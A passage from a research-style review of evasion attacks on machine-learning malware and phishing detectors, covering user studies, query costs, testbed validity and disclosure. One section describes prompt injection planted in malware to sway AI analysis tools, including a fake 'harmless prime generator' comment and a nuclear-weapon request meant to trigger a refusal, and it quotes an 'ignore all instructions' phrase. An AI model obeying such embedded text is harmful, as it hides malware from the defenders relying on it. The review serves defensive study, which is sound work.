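Suppose a query costs one cent and an hour of skilled work costs $50. The fourth team's 9,662 extra queries would cost about $97, or roughly two hours' wages. If automation saved that team more than two hours of work compared with the winners, the team's attack would have been cheaper, even though it came last of the four. The comparison would be different on Facebook, where thousands of automated queries might get an account blocked.

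The rules also influenced how the teams worked. The winners first planned to train surrogate copies of the detectors, but changed their plan when they saw that the leading team had made only a few hundred queries. The contest shows that experts can evade seven detectors without gradients, but not that they would choose to work this way if the number of queries did not matter.

### Users as part of the system

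A phishing page has to deceive a person after it has evaded the detector. MLSEC partly accounted for this by requiring the altered pages to look the same as the originals, but most studies of phishing detectors test only whether a page evades the detector.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, trained a random forest that caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept those that evaded the random forest. They also used 28 of the 100 real pages collected by Apruzzese and colleagues.

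In a user study, 470 participants in the United States each viewed 15 screenshots, which included legitimate pages and phishing pages. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages, while the other half saw altered and real evasive ones.

| Type of phishing page | Correctly identified by participants |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered background, added images or visible password | 50–56% |
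| Added typing errors | 85% |
| Real evasive pages | 63% |

Typing errors helped a page evade the forest model but made it easier for people to detect. The other three changes, including replacing a page's whole background, had no statistically significant effect on participants' detection. The researchers analysed 89 explanations for pages with a new background, and only three mentioned the background.

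Counting whether users are fooled, as well as the detector, can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose 90% of pages with typing errors evade a detector, compared with 60% of pages with a new background. If 15% of people then fall for the pages with typing errors and 50% for those with a new background, the overall success rates are 13.5% and 30%. A test of the detector alone would rank the less successful attack higher. These evasion rates are invented, since Yuan and colleagues showed participants only pages that had already evaded the forest.

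The result for the real pages is harder to interpret. Participants recognised them more often than ordinary phishing, which could mean that phishers lose some victims when they try to evade detectors. But Apruzzese and colleagues had chosen those pages because they looked odd, so it is not surprising that participants noticed them. The ordinary pages also came from an older dataset, released in 2018, and covered more brands. Yuan and colleagues describe the real pages as having bypassed the commercial detector, but the original study reports only that the detector was uncertain about them.

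Detection rates outside the study are probably lower. Yuan and colleagues told participants that the task was to spot phishing, which makes people more alert than they would be at work, so they describe the results as an upper bound. But the screenshots did not show the page's address or let participants interact with the page, either of which might have helped. A comparison between types of page is more reliable than any single percentage because both groups worked under the same conditions.

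### Text aimed at AI analysts

Some companies now use language models to help analyse suspicious files, and attackers have begun to include text aimed at these models. This is a form of prompt injection, which hides instructions for a language model in material it is supposed to examine. It exploits the difficulty models have in separating the analyst's instructions from a file's contents, and the attacker only has to write a few sentences. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example in a program that looked like an experiment. The injection failed against some of the models Check Point tested.

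Ryan Fetterman of Talos, Cisco's threat research group, has since analysed 84 more samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026 (*Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, 2026). The first family includes a comment telling AI tools that the program is harmless and only generates prime numbers. The comment does nothing when the program runs. Over the next 15 months, at least four other attackers copied it word for word into nine scripts in total.

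The best techniques swayed the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs. The malware was real, but Talos tested it on a stand-in for a deployed security tool. Another company could get a much higher or lower figure with the same samples, because the result depends on the language model, the instructions that accompany the file, and how the software separates those instructions from the file's contents. The 35% is also the rate for the best techniques rather than for the average sample, and other defences may still stop a file that misleads the language model.

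The 84 samples also do not show how common the practice is, because Talos searched specifically for text of this kind. It used CAIRN, a toolkit for tracking malware that uses or targets AI, which Fetterman (2026) had announced in September in *Introducing CAIRN*. The samples belong to only four families, so they provide much less independent evidence than 84 unrelated programs would.

The security company ESET found a similar technique in an attack on a target in Ukraine by UAC-0099, a group that ESET describes as aligned with Russia. The attackers had put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a comment in a malicious script. ESET believes they wanted a language model to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. Markovic (2026) reported the discovery at the end of August in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*.

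ESET's report is good evidence of what the attackers intended, because the comment has no other obvious purpose. The report includes no test of whether the technique works, which would depend partly on what the target's software does when a model refuses to answer. If the software responds to a refusal with further checks, the comment draws attention to the file. If it lets the file through, the attacker succeeds without persuading the model that the file is harmless. Researchers could not study this attack on a stand-in that only answers "malicious" or "benign".

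ESET recommends using several models and never letting one of them decide alone that a file is safe. How much this would help depends on transfer, meaning how often text that misleads one model also misleads the others. Suppose a piece of text misleads each of three models 35% of the time. It would mislead all three about 4% of the time if their errors were independent, but 35% of the time if they always failed together.

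Fetterman points out that the technique works only if this text is readable, so defenders can search for it. Investigators are therefore more likely to find these attacks than gradient-based ones, which may leave no recognisable trace.

### Malware in repositories and malware on computers

Even real malware may never have threatened anyone. For Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI from VirusTotal, published research and the company's own analysis service. When they searched the company's records for the same files, they found only 12 (3%) on customers' computers.

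Many of the other samples were demonstrations. Some had settings that pointed to the author's own computer, and some ransomware demanded payment to an address from which nobody could recover the money. Another group came from companies that were testing their own defences and often uploaded the same file several times. A third group was ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product to attract victims.

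The study covers malware that uses AI, was written with its help or borrows its name, so it does not measure how often attackers evade machine-learning detectors. But evasion researchers also take malware from repositories such as VirusTotal, so their samples could also be mostly malware that did not appear on customers' computers. If an attack hid half of the study's 393 samples that did not appear there but only a tenth of the 12 that did, its success rate would be 49% on the whole collection and 10% on the malware that reached customers.

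Counting files can also mislead. One of the 12, a fake recipe application, appeared at more than 50 organisations and set off 9,600 alerts. FunkSec ransomware accounts for eight of the 12 files in Unit 42's list, although the figure in the report's text is seven. A test that weights each file equally would count FunkSec eight times and the recipe application once, even though the recipe application reached far more organisations.

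The 3% may understate how much of this malware reached users. Unit 42 searched for exact copies, so it would not have counted altered versions of the same program. Its records cover only the computers of Palo Alto Networks customers from December 2024 to June 2025, so it would have missed malware that spread later or attacked other organisations.

Palo Alto Networks' software raised an alert for all 12 files, but even if the files were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 76% to 100%. Most of them belong to one family, so the uncertainty is greater than that. Unit 42's collection also excludes malware that nobody had yet identified.

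The FunkSec files suggest that engineering is becoming cheaper for attackers. FunkSec's developers produced seven versions in six days, a pace that Unit 42 attributes to help from a language model. If AI can also do some of the expert work that the MLSEC contestants did by hand, sophisticated evasion may now be cheaper than it was in 2021. Berlin's economic argument was about the cost of engineering, so it would weaken as that cost fell.

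### Evasions that nobody records

The main objection to this field evidence is that the most successful evasions are the least likely to appear in it. A phishing page that evades the detector and fools the victim may never reach an analyst, and an incident database can include only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let *g* be the true share of successful evasions that attackers prepared with gradients. Let *a* be the chance that such an evasion ends up in the records, and *b* the chance for any other evasion. The share of gradient-based evasions in the records is then

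*ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

Suppose attackers use gradients for 20% of their successful evasions, but investigators record only 1% of those evasions and 20% of the others. Gradient-based attacks would then make up about 1.2% of the records. A random sample of 100 records would have a 29% chance of containing none, even if investigators could recognise every gradient-based attack they had recorded. If both kinds of evasion were equally likely to be recorded, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one gradient-based attack.

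These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real values of *a* and *b*. The objection shows only that gradient-based attacks could be happening without appearing in the records. It doesn't undermine the positive findings that phishers blur logos and malware authors write messages to language models. The economic argument is a separate reason to expect simple methods, since criminals have little need for anything more elaborate while removing a logo is often enough.

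That reasoning applies best to criminals who want many victims at low cost. A well-funded group trying to break into one organisation might spend much more, and would have good reason to keep its method secret. Gradients did help the researchers who attacked Gmail's file-type classifier in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*.

Security companies could reduce the bias by examining files and pages that their detectors had passed as benign. They could rescan old files after detectors have improved, as Joyce and colleagues did to build their challenge set, but this finds only evasions that some later detector can recognise. Analysts could also check a random sample of benign verdicts, which does not depend on a detector but takes a lot of work. If one benign verdict in 10,000 were wrong because of an evasion attack, analysts would have to check about 30,000 to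 have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

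## How to judge whether a testbed represents a deployed system

Only a vendor can audit a random sample of its own benign verdicts. Other researchers have to compare their testbed, part by part, with what they know about the deployed system. Each mismatch can make the measured success rate too high or too low, and the errors from several mismatches can add up or partly cancel out.

### From 90% on the stand-in to 15% in use

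In this invented example, an attack evades a stand-in 90% of the time. Researchers then run 1,000 files altered in the same way through a deployed system.

| Stage | Share that continues | Files left |
|---|---|---|
| Get past earlier filters and reach the model | 60% | 600 |
| Evade the model | 35% | 210 |
| Pass later checks | 80% | 168 |
| Still do their harm | 90% | 151 |

The overall success rate is 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.15, a sixth of the laboratory figure. Some malicious files would have got through unaltered. If 50 of the original 1,000 would have, the attack adds about ten percentage points, not 15.

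Multiplying the shares is valid only if each share is measured on files that passed the earlier stages. Suppose researchers check a random sample of altered files and find that 90% work. Broken files are more likely to look harmless, so they may be overrepresented among the 168 that passed every check. If half of those 168 are broken, the true success rate is 8%.

The uncertainties also combine. If researchers estimate each share *p* from a separate sample of *n* files, the standard error of the logarithm of the overall rate is roughly

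√(sum of (1 − *p*) / (*np*) over the four shares)

With 100 files per share, this gives 0.17, and the 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 11% to 21%. Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from the 35%, so the researchers would narrow the interval most by testing more files against the model.

A testbed can also make an attack look too weak if it leaves out the deployed system's weakest component. Suppose researchers test a document scanner alone and correctly find that an attack evades it 10% of the time. In the deployed system, a file-type classifier decides which scanner examines each file, as in Gmail. The attacker misleads this classifier 70% of the time, and the wrong scanner misses 95% of the files it receives. The share of files that gets through is then 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 ≈ 0.70. If 90% of those files still work, the attack succeeds 63% of the time.

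*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reviews a real attack on Cylance, an antivirus product that combined a machine-learning detector with an allowlist meant to prevent false alarms. Researchers worked out what was on the allowlist and used it to make malicious files look benign. A testbed without an allowlist would not have had this weakness.

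In another case that Raff and colleagues review, researchers copied Proofpoint's spam filter and used the copy to evade the deployed model. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because other parts of Proofpoint's system still worked. That is plausible, but their source is the company's own response, and they give no figure for how many messages would have reached an inbox.

### Data, place in the pipeline and threshold

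A comparison should start with the data: where the files came from, how old they are, who labelled them and which malware families they include. Easy data make a detector look too accurate before the attack, as Kaya and colleagues found with sandbox traces. The data can also make the attack's success rate higher or lower than it would be against the deployed system. The rate will be too high if the attack exploits an accident of the training data that the stand-in relies on. Old training data also tend to make it too high, because vendors may since have learned to detect the technique. The rate will be too low if the test includes only malware that every product recognises, because this leaves out borderline files that need little alteration.

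The detector's place in the pipeline determines which files it receives. A researcher who tests the model on every altered file includes files that earlier filters would have stopped, and so overestimates the attack's overall success rate. But the files that get past those filters are harder to classify, so the same test may underestimate how often those files evade the model, and this error needs to be estimated separately from the first.

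Evtimov and colleagues also describe what happens when one model in a deployed system fails to stop an invalid input. Later models receive data they cannot handle properly, and their erratic responses can give an attacker useful information. A testbed that feeds its model only well-formed inputs will miss this weakness.

For the other stages, researchers should list every component that can affect the outcome, including allowlists, the rules that combine scores, and protections that don't use machine learning. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) drew on a security exercise at Microsoft and concluded that access controls and permissions were still the most important protection for systems that use machine learning. The measured attack success rate will be too high if the testbed leaves out a protection and too low if it leaves out a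 weak component. Researchers who don't know what they have left out can't tell whether their rate is too high or too low.

The false-positive rate is easier to match because researchers can move the stand-in's threshold. Suppose benign files' scores follow a bell curve, and altered malicious files' scores follow the same curve shifted up by 1.5 standard deviations. The table shows how many altered files fall below the threshold.

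| False-positive rate | Altered files that evade the detector |
|---|---|
| 10% | 41% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 94% |

The model and the attack are the same in every row. A stand-in that raises more false alarms than the product therefore makes evasion look too hard, if its model is as good as the product's. If the product's model is better, the stand-in may make evasion look too easy. Researchers who don't know a product's false-positive rate can report the attack's success at several false-positive rates.

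### The attacker's access, feedback and costs

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning, defines white-box access as full knowledge of a system, including its training data and design. Other researchers use the term more loosely, so a study should list what its attacker knows and can do, including whether the attacker knows which features the detector uses.

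A test that gives attackers more access than they would have in practice overstates their success rate. Raff and colleagues cite a computer-vision experiment by Richards and colleagues in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. The 33% figure can't be used to correct results for malware detectors, because they have different features and allow different changes.

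The feedback attackers get matters as much as what they know. Researchers should check whether real attackers would see a score, a verdict or nothing, and how many tries they would get before the system acts against them. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks can evade a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to run against a model on the attacker's own computer, but hard to make to an online service that blocks suspicious accounts. Evtimov and colleagues recommend that a system stop showing its models' responses after several suspicious inputs. A testbed without this limit overstates how well repeated attacks would work against a system that has it.

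Testbeds can also restrict attackers too much. A testbed that allows one attempt per file is a poor test of a product that an attacker can install and query repeatedly. Raff and colleagues rate white-box evasion as impractical against the average company, except when the product is installed on customers' computers, where a determined attacker can reverse-engineer it. Their ratings are their own judgement, not measurements of how often such attacks occur.

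The last check is whether the attacker has an easier option. Raff and colleagues argue that malware authors don't need machine learning because they can evade "all modern anti-virus systems" by packing their files. "All" is an overstatement, because in the 2018 experiments by Fleshman and colleagues, in which Raff also took part, one of the four commercial products caught 95% of packed malware. But where an easy method does work against a product, a harder attack's success rate in a testbed is a poor guide to the losses to expect.

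### Working files, updates and human response

Whether altered inputs still work is one of the more laborious criteria to check. Vassilev and colleagues describe two methods that keep altered measurements within realistic limits. FENCE takes account of mathematical relationships between features, and the other method learns the limits from data and expresses them as logical rules. Both remove some impossible inputs, but measurements that are consistent with each other may still not correspond to a working file. Researchers should therefore run the files that evaded the detector, or a random sample of them, and check that they do what the originals did. The success rate will be too high if broken files count as successes, and too low if the test imposes limits that a real attacker would not face, such as a maximum change to a file's size.

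Updates are harder to reproduce. Raff and colleagues suggest that even retraining a model every three months can stop existing attacks from working. Suppose an attacker sends 100 files a day for ten days, using a technique that succeeds 15% of the time, and the vendor blocks the technique after two days. About 30 files would succeed, whereas a testbed with a fixed model would give a figure of 150.

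Vendors can't always replace a vulnerable model quickly. Evtimov and colleagues found that other software in a deployed system often expected a model's outputs to follow a particular pattern, so engineers could not simply replace the model. Sometimes they had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had produced enough data. As a result, known weaknesses could persist for a long time. A testbed that assumes quick retraining would underestimate how long an attack keeps working. Evtimov and colleagues had more success leaving the model alone and adding defences around it, which engineers could change faster. NIST (2026) also favours continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems, so a test result should include the date and version of the product.

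If a product sends uncertain files to human analysts, a testbed should record "uncertain" as a separate outcome. Counting those files as evasions assumes that analysts miss all of them, and counting them as detections assumes that analysts catch all of them quickly. The true evasion rate lies between the rates these two methods give, and researchers can report both when they have no data on the analysts.

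### Checking a stand-in against its target

A stand-in that meets these criteria is more plausible, but the direct check is to run the same small set of attacks on both the stand-in and the product. The attacks should work in different ways, because if they all add content to a file, agreement between the two systems reveals little about attacks that disguise behaviour. The set should also include unaltered files, to show what each system misses without an attack, and random changes, to show how much of an attack's success depends on skill.

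Researchers can prepare files on the stand-in and submit the same files to both systems, which tests how well attacks transfer, or they can run each attack from scratch against each system, which tests how vulnerable each one is to an attacker who adapts. The two designs may give very different results, so researchers should choose the one that matches their claim. Either way, they should decide which files to use, how many tries to allow and what counts as success before they see any results.

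The following invented results come from 100 files per attack.

| Attack | Success on the stand-in | Success on the product |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% |
| B | 75% | 35% |
| C | 60% | 12% |
| D | 40% | 20% |
| E | 20% | 5% |

The first comparison is between how the stand-in and the product rank the five attacks. They agree on the order of nine of the ten pairs and differ only on C and D. If the two rankings were unrelated, agreement at least this close would occur about 4% of the time, so the stand-in appears to be useful for separating strong attacks from weak ones.

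It is less clear that A is the best attack on the product. Treating the two groups of files as independent, the 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from −8 to +18 percentage points. If both attacks started from the same files, a paired comparison can be more precise. Let *b* be the number of files on which only A succeeded, *c* the number on which only B did, and *n* the total. The lead is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of about

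√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

If *b* is 8 and *c* is 3, the interval narrows to between −1 and +11 points, so B could still be better, but only slightly.

The success rates agree much less well. Success on the product is between 20% and 50% of success on the stand-in, depending on the attack, so no single correction factor works. For example, applying the average ratio for the other four attacks, 0.42, to attack C gives a predicted success rate of 25%, but the actual rate is 12%. Leaving out each attack in turn like this is a useful test because researchers usually want to predict the result of an attack that is untried on the product.

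Researchers should also decide in advance how large a difference between the testbed and the deployed system they will accept. With success rates near 15%, estimating the difference to within five percentage points takes about 390 files on each system, and more if the files include groups of similar ones. A non-significant difference in a smaller test doesn't show that the systems match.

Šrndić and Laskov made a partial check of this kind by comparing PDFrate with their local copies, but they tested only one version of the product and one attack.

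### Matching the criteria to the claim

How closely a testbed must match the deployed system depends on the purpose of the test. The table lists the minimum match needed to support claims about a deployed system.

| Criterion | Existence claim | Ranking claim | Rate claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working inputs | At least one confirmed success | The same check for every attack | A measured share that work |
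| Attacker's access | Possible for a real attacker | Realistic feedback and equal budgets | Realistic knowledge, feedback, tries and costs |
| Data and date | The product shares the cause of the weakness | A similar mix of files | The current mix of files |
| Place and other stages | Needed if the claim covers the whole system | All stages that might affect the attacks differently | All stages |
| False-positive rate | The weakness persists at the product's threshold | The same or a similar rate | The same rate |
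| Updates and human response | The date of the test | Included if they affect the attacks differently | Included for the period of the forecast |

A claim that an attack can succeed against a single model can be tested without the later stages, but it must then be limited to that model. A ranking of attacks can be correct despite large errors in the measured rates if the errors affect all the attacks alike. For example, a filter that stops 40% of every attack's files doesn't change their order. Such errors would make a claim about the rates themselves wrong, so that kind of claim also needs validation against the product.

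The rate matters because companies use it to decide which defences to buy. Raff and colleagues offer a simple model of this decision. Let *A* be an ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that attackers have altered, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model is as accurate on altered inputs as on others, and that all errors cost the same. Ignoring the cost of training, the robust model breaks even when

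*z* = *pA*

With 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of inputs, the company can afford to lose 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

If only a share *s* of attacks succeeds, the same reasoning gives

*z* = *p*(*s* + *A* − 1)

The company can accept losing up to 0.85 points of accuracy at a success rate of 90%, but only 0.10 at 15%. A company that relied on the laboratory figure in the first example could buy a defence that causes more errors than it prevents. A missed ransomware program usually does far more harm than a false alarm, which would justify a larger loss of accuracy. Raff and colleagues also recommend careful checks of randomly chosen predictions, which would let the company put an upper limit on *p* instead of guessing it.

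### Four ways to get closer to the real system

Raff and colleagues say researchers have no ready-made benchmarks or frameworks for studying a whole system. Researchers can come closer to studying a whole system in several ways, each with drawbacks.

| Route | Access | Reproducibility | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership with a vendor | Potentially the whole system and its records | Low, because few outsiders get the same access | Limited if the vendor controls publication |
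| Published production component | Full access to one part | High, while the same version is available | High |
| Held-back field data | Realistic inputs, but no live system | Good, if the data stay fixed | Moderate, because the owner chooses the data |
| Bug bounty | A live product, within the programme's rules | Low once the vendor fixes the weakness | Good for choosing tests, less so for publishing |

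Partnerships offer the best evidence on the other stages, but readers may have to trust the researchers' account. Evtimov and colleagues, for example, name no product and give no success rates. A partnership agreement could reduce this problem by letting the researchers publish whatever they find once the vendor has had time to fix it.

A published component such as Magika lets anyone repeat an experiment on the same model. But publishing it also helps attackers, and it represents the deployed system less accurately as the vendor updates its private version. Evtimov and colleagues found that designers preferred to keep their systems obscure, so few such components may be published.

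A vendor or research group can hold back sensitive field data collected from users' machines and run outsiders' detectors on it. This gives everyone the same test and keeps the users' data private. The owner should limit the number of submissions, because researchers who submit hundreds of versions can end up tuning their detectors to the hidden data.

This method is much better for measuring ordinary detection than for measuring evasion. A trace shows what the original program did on a customer's computer, but not what an altered version would have done. Researchers can edit the trace, but that is a feature-space attack. To test a working attack, the owner would have to run new files on machines that resemble its customers', and those machines may again behave like a sandbox.

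Bug bounties pay outsiders to report weaknesses. They are well suited to showing that a weakness exists, because one confirmed example is usually enough for a report. They reveal little about how often attacks succeed, since participants have no reason to report their failures and the number of reports depends on the size of the reward. A vendor could learn more by asking participants to record every attempt and to test an agreed set of attacks alongside their own.

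Researchers can also combine these routes. For example, they could develop an attack on a published component, then ask the vendor to run 200 of the resulting files through an isolated copy of the full system. The vendor would keep control of its product, and outsiders could repeat most of the work.

### Permission, disclosure and harm

Before testing a live system, researchers need permission from every organisation with authority over it. There may be more than one, since a vendor may run its product on another company's servers or process a customer's mail. The permission should specify the accounts, methods and dates, and who can stop the test. A bounty programme's rules give permission only for the targets and methods they cover.

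Harmless test files are the safest, but removing the harmful behaviour can invalidate the experiment. If researchers remove the code that encrypts a victim's files, a behavioural detector has nothing to detect and may be right to call the program benign. Isolated machines allow more realistic tests, but researchers should report which protections the isolation switched off, because the absence of any one of them can make evasion look too easy.

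Test files can also affect people outside the experiment, so researchers should ask the vendor to exclude the files from shared blocklists and training data. The vendor can remove them afterwards if it has a record of what the researchers sent.

Cylance and Proofpoint learned of the weaknesses in their products from the people who found them, and both companies took steps to fix them. The time between private disclosure and publication should depend partly on how fast a vendor can act. Evtimov and colleagues observed slow updates, which is a reason to allow more time, but an open-ended delay would leave customers unaware of a weakness that attackers might also find. An attack on one product can also work on others, so informing one vendor may not be enough.

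Evtimov and colleagues propose a public database of machine-learning failures, modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities. Shared examples would help vendors retrain models and researchers build better testbeds. But a public collection of working malware that evades detection would also help attackers. A safer version could list the type of weakness and the affected versions publicly but restrict the files to approved defenders.

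### What NIST's guidance covers

The voluntary 2025 guide by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which they occur. This gives researchers a common way to describe much of a testbed, but a good description is not evidence that the testbed resembles a product. Two studies can fit the same category and still differ in their thresholds, data and number of tries.

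In their guide, Vassilev and colleagues report that a lack of reliable benchmarks makes papers on defences "routinely incomparable", because the studies rely on different assumptions and methods. They recommend that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, using attacks designed for it, and measure robustness together with accuracy and other properties. They deliberately do not say how much risk an organisation should accept.

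NIST published a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), on November 9, 2026, and is taking comments until December 18. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, AI systems that can take actions as well as give answers. These attacks will matter more for testbeds as security companies give language models a larger role in examining files. A testbed for an agentic system has to reproduce the model's tools and permissions, since a misleading file could affect the model's actions as well as its verdict.

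### Attacking real systems and studying small ones

In the 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini judged published attacks by whether they contained new ideas, targeted a real system and assumed a realistic attacker. Carlini argued that researchers had become very good at generating adversarial examples and should now attack real systems. For malware detectors, this would mean working with almost no queries and without knowing the features or the model. The usual mathematical limits on the size of a change would also no longer matter.

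Carlini's main reason for studying real systems was scientific. They expose the limits of existing tools because they break assumptions that researchers have stopped noticing. By that standard, an attack that fails on a product can be valuable if it shows why the laboratory method doesn't work there. This argument doesn't require a representative sample of products, but a single failure would not support a claim about how often attacks fail.

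Evtimov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the defenders' side but recommend that researchers study whole systems, including all the connections between models and other software. Their own work relied on inside access. An outsider who attacks a live product sees only its final response, and may learn less about the cause of a failure than someone with a good copy of the pipeline. Evtimov and colleagues also object to treating a high benchmark score as a solution, because a benchmark uses fixed attack methods while real attackers adapt.

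Small controlled studies serve a different purpose. Raff and colleagues doubt that most attacks pose much practical risk, but they still defend laboratory research because it shows what models learn and why harmless-looking changes can cause errors. Answering these questions requires controlled comparisons, which are rarely possible on a live product.

Raff and colleagues' account of Cylance suggests that this kind of research can help improve deployed systems, although they say it is not a productive way to do so. They describe the attack on Cylance as a rediscovery of one that Lowd and Meek had studied on spam filters years before, for which researchers had already proposed several defences. A small study had therefore identified a weakness that later appeared in a commercial product, and Raff and colleagues suggest that better knowledge of the literature might have helped.

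The Cylance case doesn't show how often laboratory weaknesses turn up in products, because nobody keeps a similar record of the weaknesses that don't. Researchers could start one by running a shared set of attacks on both research models and products, and publishing the results whether or not the attacks succeed.
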